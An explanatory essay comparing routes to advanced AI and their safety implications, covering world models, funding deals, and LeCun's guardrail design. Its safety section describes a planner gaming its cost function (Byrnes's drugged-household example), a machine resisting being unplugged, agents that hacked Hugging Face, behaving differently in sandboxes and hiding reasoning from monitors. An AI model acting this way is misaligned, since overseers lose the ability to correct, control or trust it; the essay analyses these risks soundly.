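V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a robot values its position beside the cup at 10. It pushes the cup over, receives a reward of −5, and values the resulting mess at 4. If γ is 0.9, the term in brackets is −5 + 3.6 − 10 = −11.4. If α is 0.1, the robot lowers its estimate from 10 to 8.86. Once someone has defined the reward, nobody has to label the fall as a mistake, and the robot can keep learning this way for as long as it runs.

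In April 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers were running out of useful human data and that agents should learn over years from the results of their own actions. An agent helping someone to get fit, for example, could take its reward from the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. They pointed to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that he was trying to raise $1 billion.

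Sutton and Silver agree with LeCun that an agent should predict the consequences of its actions, but they disagree with him about rewards. In his lecture slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a learned model, because trial and error takes so many attempts.

LLM developers have already adopted part of Sutton and Silver's programme, since they use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers. But they start from a model trained on data from the internet, and Sutton told Patel that he doubts this is a useful foundation. Astra is evidence against him, because its broad training let it control robot arms in unfamiliar tasks better than models built for that purpose. Astra still fits his criticism in another way, because its parameters don't change as it works. It can only adjust within a task or write notes for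 the next one.

### Sutskever: a return to research

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling as a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it built GPT-3. He left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end because "we have but one internet". In November 2025 he told Patel that the field had gone from an age of research (2012 to 2020) to an age of scaling (2020 to 2025), and was now returning to research with much larger computers.

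Sutskever worries about how poorly models generalise compared with people. He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and later has the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first student, which would explain why they score highly on tests but still make baffling mistakes at work.

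Sutskever thinks part of the answer may be something like Sutton's V(s), an ability to sense halfway through a task whether it is going well. Emotions may do this for people. He mentioned a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever wants to build a system that starts out like a very able teenager and learns each job by doing it, but he would not tell Patel how. He has not made video or 3D scenes central to the plan. His company intended to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, but by late 2025 he saw more value in letting the public see powerful AI in stages.

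He said that the age of scaling was over, not that progress would stop, so the enormous improvement in LLMs in the year after that interview doesn't necessarily contradict him. The companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from more computing power and how much from new ideas.

### Marcus: symbols and explicit models

Gary Marcus has made the same basic objection to neural networks since the 1990s. In one experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which always end in 0. Given 0111, an odd number, it tended to answer 0110. The network had learned that the last digit is always 0, whereas a person would see the rule "output equals input". LeWorldModel's trouble with new background colours may be the same kind of failure.

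Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply rules to any value. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed building them around cognitive models, which are explicit, updatable records of what exists and what is happening. A conventional chess program has such a model because it stores the position of every piece. In 2025 he complained that LLMs could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. Othello-GPT shows that a network can develop an internal board without anyone designing it, but that board often had errors that an explicitly stored board would avoid.

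Marcus therefore agrees with LeCun that AI needs a world model, but not that it should be a list of numbers nobody can read. He still holds his view after the Riemann hypothesis proof, and he can claim some credit for the method, in which Claude proposed steps and Lean, a symbolic program, rejected the bad ones. The robot trials were also hybrids, since Astra chose the positions and conventional software calculated the joint angles. But if this counts as the neurosymbolic AI he asked for, the LLM companies reached it by scaling their models and adding tools, without the change of direction he has called for.

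### What the start-ups sell

Louis Castricato had studied LLMs for more than seven years when he left Brown University to start Overworld, which builds game worlds that change as a character moves through them. He said of LLM research, "Now it's just applications," in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). In the same article, published in June, Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. Less than three months later, Astra was moving real objects with robot arms, though Hebert's point that contact is difficult still holds.

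Runway, a New York company best known for selling video generators to film-makers, released a world model called GWM-1 in December 2025. It has versions for explorable scenes, talking characters and robot training, so Runway can sell the same research to film studios and robotics laboratories, though only the laboratories need the physics to be accurate.

General Intuition came out of Medal, a service where people share clips of their video game play. The clips are unusually good training data because players tend to save their best and worst moments, which a random recording would mostly miss. General Intuition uses them to train agents that can find their way through a space and react to events. OpenAI had reportedly offered $500 million for Medal.

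Decart, an Israeli company, became known in 2024 for Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft in which a neural network generates every frame. Its current models are Lucy, which edits live video, and a newer Oasis for testing robots and self-driving cars, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026). Decart also developed DOS, software that makes AI models run faster on different chips.

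### The deals of autumn 2026

On October 22, the carmaker Rivian announced that it had bought Third Dimension, a start-up with 15 staff, for an undisclosed price. Dina (2026) explains in *Rivian buys Third Dimension AI to simulate real-world driving scenes* that the start-up's software turns camera footage into 3D scenes. Rivian receives more than 400,000 driving sequences a day from its customers' vehicles. Its engineers can now take a difficult moment from one of these sequences, move the other cars or change the weather, and run it again. The software is close to Li's idea of a simulator that other programs can use, but it only has to simulate roads accurately.

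Amazon's talks with Decart ended in a deal on November 23 that did not include the world models. Amazon agreed to hire Decart's founders and technical staff and to buy its DOS software for a reported $7.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*. Amazon wants to use the software to get more out of Trainium, its own AI chip. The deal still needed regulatory clearance, according to Dina (2026) in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*. Amazon will pay in shares, and the payment depends on targets over five years, according to Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026).

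Anthropic considered buying Decart for $6 billion but withdrew in September, and Nvidia declined to reopen its own talks, as i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) reports. Because Amazon was buying chip optimization technology, the price is very weak evidence of the value of world models. Decart's world-model research may still have contributed indirectly to that technology, because a company that has to generate a new frame every few hundredths of a second has a strong reason to write fast software.

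### Following the money

The table lists the main world-model deals alongside some of the largest sums going into LLMs. The figure for Meta comes from MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

| Company | Main approach | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Intuition | Agents trained on game clips | $134 million raised | October 2025 |
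| Runway | Video generation and world models | $315 million raised | February 2026 |
| World Labs | 3D scenes | $1 billion raised | February 2026 |
| AMI Labs | JEPA | $1.03 billion raised | March 2026 |
| Decart | World models and chip software | $300 million raised | May 2026 |
| World Labs, bought by AMD | 3D scenes | $8.2 billion in shares | Agreed September, closed November 2026 |
| Third Dimension, bought by Rivian | Driving scenes | Undisclosed | October 2026 |
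| Decart's software and staff, to Amazon | Chip software | About $7.5 billion in shares | Agreed November 2026 |
| xAI | LLMs | $20 billion raised | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | LLMs | $30 billion raised | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | LLMs | $122 billion raised | March 2026 |
| Meta | LLMs | Over $600 billion planned in the US over three years | Reported August 2026 |

The five world-model funding rounds total about $2.8 billion. OpenAI raised 44 times as much in one round, and Meta would spend $2.8 billion in about five days if it spread its planned spending evenly over three years. The comparison with Meta is a little unfair, because its data centres could also train world models and will serve its existing products.

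LLM developers attract more money partly because they already have a huge number of paying customers, which is a good reason to invest in them whether or not LLMs lead to AGI. World-model companies have customers too, but a film studio that pays Runway or a carmaker that buys a driving simulator doesn't need LeCun's theory of intelligence to be right. Both could get what they paid for even if a general-purpose LLM ended up controlling every robot.

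An investor who thinks LeCun is almost certainly wrong could still sensibly buy shares in AMI Labs, and in OpenAI as well. AMI Labs was worth about $4.5 billion after its funding round. If it would be worth $200 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an investor would break even on average at a 2.3% chance of success, ignoring delays and later share issues.

The funding imbalance also makes the technical results harder to interpret. Astra beat the world-action model DreamZero at picking up objects, but its general training had received far more investment. Supporters of LLMs can fairly reply that LLMs earned that investment by improving predictably as they grew. But V-JEPA 2's largest encoder had a billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2 had in 2019, so its results are weak evidence of what JEPA could do with an LLM developer's budget.

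## What does each route mean for safety?

LeCun thinks LLMs are too limited to threaten humanity, and that his own design would be safe because it could act only to meet goals that people had built into it. Anyone who expects LLMs to overtake people at most mental work within a few years has to ask who will control them, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that scaling today's models is already dangerous. People who favor the same route can also disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, also wants to build AI around a world model, yet he warns that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

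### LeCun's guardrails

Developers mostly make LLMs behave well by training them further after they have learned to predict text. LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", as he put it in the talk that Language Log transcribed. In LeCun's 2022 paper, the safety comes from the intrinsic cost, the part of the machine that engineers write by hand and training can't alter. It is a weighted sum of separate drives:

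intrinsic cost = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + …

Each IC scores one thing about a predicted state s, such as overheating, a low battery or a person in pain, and each u sets how much it counts. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun added fixed terms called guardrails. The planner applies them to every predicted step of a plan, so a robot can't do something terrible halfway through and still score well for the result.

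LeCun gave examples in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that Turing Award, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. He considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. The Decoder adds simpler rules of his, such as not swinging an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

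LeCun's planner has an advantage over a fine-tuned LLM because it checks every plan against the same rule, however the request was worded. An LLM that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still comply with an oddly worded one. But the planner can check only the outcomes it predicts. If it doesn't detect a child behind the kitchen counter, the rule won't penalize a plan to swing the knife. Claude models have shown a similar weakness. They behaved well in written situations but much worse when they controlled a simulated robot and misread the scene.

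The weights are another weak point. If breaking a guardrail adds 60 to a plan's cost but finishing the task sooner lowers it by 100, the planner will break the guardrail. Engineers could instead make the planner reject every plan that breaks a guardrail, but then a robot in a crowded kitchen might never move. In LeCun's paper, the configurator, the module that adapts the machine to each task, can also change the weights. He warned that adjusting the hard-wired drives in complicated ways might make them difficult to control.

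The guardrails also don't cover everything the machine does. In the quick mode that LeCun proposed for familiar tasks, a separate network picks actions without using the world model or the cost. It learns from plans that passed the guardrails, but nothing checks the actions it picks in a new situation before the machine carries them out.

### A cost that scores the wrong thing

Even a planner that predicts perfectly needs a cost function that captures what people want. Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write one for a highly capable machine. Byrnes works full-time on this problem and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such a machine would work.

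In his paper, LeCun says only that the machine might find people's company and praise rewarding, be pleased by their joy and dislike their pain. Byrnes tried to turn this into something an engineer could build. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on five questions. A network would learn to imitate the ratings, and engineers would freeze it inside the cost module. The table applies his scheme to two situations, giving each question equal weight. The scores for the drugged household are his, and those for the ordinary evening are illustrative.

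| Question | An ordinary family evening | People strapped to beds and given heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot interacting with people? | 7 | 10 |
| Are people nearby joyful? | 6 | 10 |
| Is it in people's company? | 8 | 10 |
| Is someone praising it? | 2 | 10 |
| Is someone in pain? (subtracted) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 40 |

The machine's cost function is minus the total, so it ranks the second household higher, where delirious people keep thanking it for the drug. Engineers could subtract 30 for tying people up, which would cut that plan's score from 40 to 10. The planner might then find a plan that puts the drug in their food, which would score nearly 40 without any straps. Each new rule excludes the plans its writers thought of, and the planner keeps searching the rest.

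Byrnes thinks the machine might do this because two learned networks have to judge situations unlike any they have seen, and a good planner will seek out their mistakes. The frozen network may give absurdly high ratings to strange scenes. The critic, which predicts future costs, may misjudge an untried plan. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did something similar in 2018, when it learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Byrnes considers penalising unfamiliar plans, but thinks the obvious ways to do this would cripple the machine's ability to learn and invent.

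He also objects to several of the drives in LeCun's paper, which include hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine designed to keep its battery full has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Removing that drive doesn't solve the problem, because almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to design a better solar cell can't do so if someone turns it off.

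One commenter on Byrnes's post noted that the cost module would read the world model's latent representations, not raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make the ratings more robust, but replied that the representations keep changing as the model learns, while the cost module stays fixed. Klindt and colleagues later proved that even an ideal encoder may rotate the true variables, so a fixed rule that takes "distance to the nearest person" from one number could be measuring something else after retraining.

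Another commenter suggested updating the world model very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people and safety checks could keep up. This would give up much of the continual learning that makes LeCun's design attractive. A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture to address Byrnes's objections.

### How LeCun answers such objections

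LeCun doesn't appear to have replied to Byrnes directly, but he has given a general answer in lectures and interviews, that engineers will find the right objectives by trial and error. In the 2024 slides he wrote that they would test systems in isolated environments (sandboxes), and that people already have experience designing objectives for powerful entities: "It's called law making." He compares the job to making aircraft safe, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that building AI to proper safety standards would be safer than building jets. According to the Korean reporter 박, he added that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no AI could suddenly appear and take over.

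This is a reasonable answer for the robots that exist now. V-JEPA 2-AC is slow and makes small moves, so engineers can watch it fail and correct it. The comparisons with aircraft and law are less reassuring for a more capable planner. Unlike an aircraft, such a planner could look for gaps in its safety rules, as companies do with the law, and legislators often close those gaps only after the damage is done. If a machine can tell a sandbox from the real world, its good behaviour in the sandbox may also be a poor guide to what it will do outside.

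LeCun comes close to conceding Byrnes's technical point in his slides, which list "Learning Cost Modules" and preventing bad plans in situations where the world model is unreliable among the problems still to solve. Two slides later, he says guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". That could be true once someone solves both problems, but it isn't a reason to expect a solution. His company, AMI Labs, also describes its future systems as "controllable and safe".

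Byrnes disagrees with LeCun partly about the order of the work. If researchers learn to build capable planners before they learn to write safe cost functions, anyone who knows the method could build a machine with no regard for people. LeCun adds to this risk by insisting that AI platforms be open source, because a person with the code can delete his guardrails, even though training can't alter them. In his slides, he answers that the "Good Guys' AI police" would defeat any evil AI. This assumes that the police have better machines and that defence is no harder than attack.

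### LeCun against Amodei

LeCun told Fortune in October 2026 that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about recent incidents involving rogue AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and called the incidents "totally preventable".

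He called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy", and said that Amodei and Sam Altman were frightening the public and harming the industry by warning that AI could kill everyone. He linked their fears to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes AI risk very seriously, but the source of those fears doesn't show whether they are correct. Forlini notes that Amodei denies being an adherent of the movement.

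LeCun defended the agents by saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He meant that they hadn't rebelled, but Byrnes's machine with the heroin would also be doing exactly what its cost module specified. If agents can hack a company while following their instructions, people have to specify objectives very carefully, and LeCun's design relies on objectives even more than an LLM does.

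Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the progress of LLMs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The proposed wait shows he is worried about models speeding up AI research, which depends much more on code and mathematics than on robots.

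It is hard to infer from LeCun's criticism of LLMs that they are safe. 박 reports that in Seoul LeCun called current AI too unintelligent to control humanity, yet he already grants that LLMs are good at mathematics and software. An AI that can't load a dishwasher can still break into a computer network. LeCun could therefore be right that LLMs don't understand the physical world and wrong that they aren't dangerous. Amodei's argument is also incomplete, because skill at hacking doesn't by itself show that a system could permanently escape human control, and physical limits might slow such a system down.

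### Bengio's AI without goals

Some researchers want world models mainly for safety. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains their appeal for systems that must anticipate change and make decisions under uncertainty. Bengio wants to separate this ability to predict from the desire to act. He founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times reports that it has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

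Bengio and colleagues described the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that proposes theories to explain its data, and a second part that uses the theories to answer questions. It would have no goals of its own. Developers could use it to check the actions of an ordinary AI agent by asking how likely each one was to cause harm:

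P(harm | action) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose a robot wants to pour boiling water into a cup. The Scientist AI estimates a 90% chance that the cup is sound and a 10% chance that it is cracked. Pouring has a 1% chance of hurting someone if the cup is sound and a 60% chance if it is cracked, so the total risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. With a limit of 5%, the Scientist AI would block the action. A model that used only the most likely theory, that the cup is sound, would estimate the risk at 1% and let the robot pour.

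So the world model has to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. V-JEPA 2-AC makes a single prediction, so it couldn't do this calculation, and a JEPA whose representation left out the crack wouldn't include the second theory. No computer can weigh every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the answer, and it might give a wrong answer with high confidence in the unfamiliar cases that matter most. Bengio and others have studied a stricter rule that uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. In this example the rule would put the risk at 60%, but applying it in every situation could stop a robot from doing something as ordinary as pouring tea.

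The system would also have to identify what counts as harm, which raises Byrnes's problem of rating human wellbeing again. Bengio's design removes the machine's own motives for doing damage, but its users may still have such motives. They could easily turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action was most likely to achieve a goal, then carrying out the answer.

### Proofs about the physical world

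*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, proposes combining a mathematical world model, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the AI's behaviour will stay within those outcomes, or at least put an upper limit on the chance that it won't. ARIA, a British research agency, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple.

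Such a proof is only about the model. If the verifier shows that the chance of failure inside the model is at most ε, and there is a chance δ that the model is wrong in some way that matters, then

P(failure in the real world) ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, the proof can only guarantee that the chance of failure is at most 1.0001%. Improving the proof would barely help, because nearly all the risk comes from the model.

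The world model therefore has to meet two strict conditions. It may leave out details, as LeCun wants, but only those that can't turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one, and it has to be explicit enough for a computer to reason about. A video generator that usually predicts correctly how a cup will fall meets neither condition. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough models of the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, or measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use them. The approach looks more practical for a narrow system with well-understood physics, such as a power grid or a robot in a fenced-off area.

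AI has made one part of this programme easier. In November 2026 the proof checker Lean verified Alpöge and Claude's very long proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the length of a safety proof is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2024. But a mathematical proof deals only with what its definitions cover, whereas a safety proof has to hold in a real place, such as a kitchen, that contains things nobody put in the definitions.

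### What people can inspect

If nobody can guarantee that an AI is safe, people will want to see what it intends before it acts. The designs offer them different things to look at:

| Design | What an inspector can see | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | Written reasoning | The model may reason without writing it down |
| JEPA planner | Each candidate plan and its score | The numbers have no labels |
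| Interactive video world model | A film of the expected result | It can look right when the physics is wrong |
| 3D scene with a physics engine | Sizes, positions and forces | Wrong or missing properties, such as a crack |

Written reasoning is by far the easiest to read, but it is becoming a less reliable guide. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also found that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

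*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that LeCun's design, in which an AI plans explicitly with a purely predictive world model, would be much easier to interpret, provided that people can understand the model's hidden states. When V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot, an engineer can record every move it evaluated and the scores that determined its choice. An LLM's written explanation, by contrast, may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

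The hidden states are hard to interpret, though, and a score doesn't show whether the robot's model predicts that the cup will stand or fall. LeCun's 2024 slides show one remedy, a separately trained decoder that turns V-JEPA's representations back into pictures. But a decoder has to fill in whatever the representation leaves out. It could draw an undamaged cup because undamaged cups are common, even though the representation contains no information about whether this one is cracked.

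Researchers may also be able to recover an LLM agent's predictions without relying on what it writes. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) asks what good performance alone proves about an agent's internals. Conant and Ashby argued in their Good Regulator Theorem of 1970 that successful control requires a model, but on an easy task that "model" could amount to always taking the same action. Richens's theorem avoids this problem because it covers only agents that succeed at many different goals, and an inspector could use its method to infer an agent's predictions from its choices. But Richens and colleagues tested the method only in a small artificial environment. A safety inspector would need it to work in a real setting such as a kitchen, with an agent that might choose differently if it knew it was being tested.
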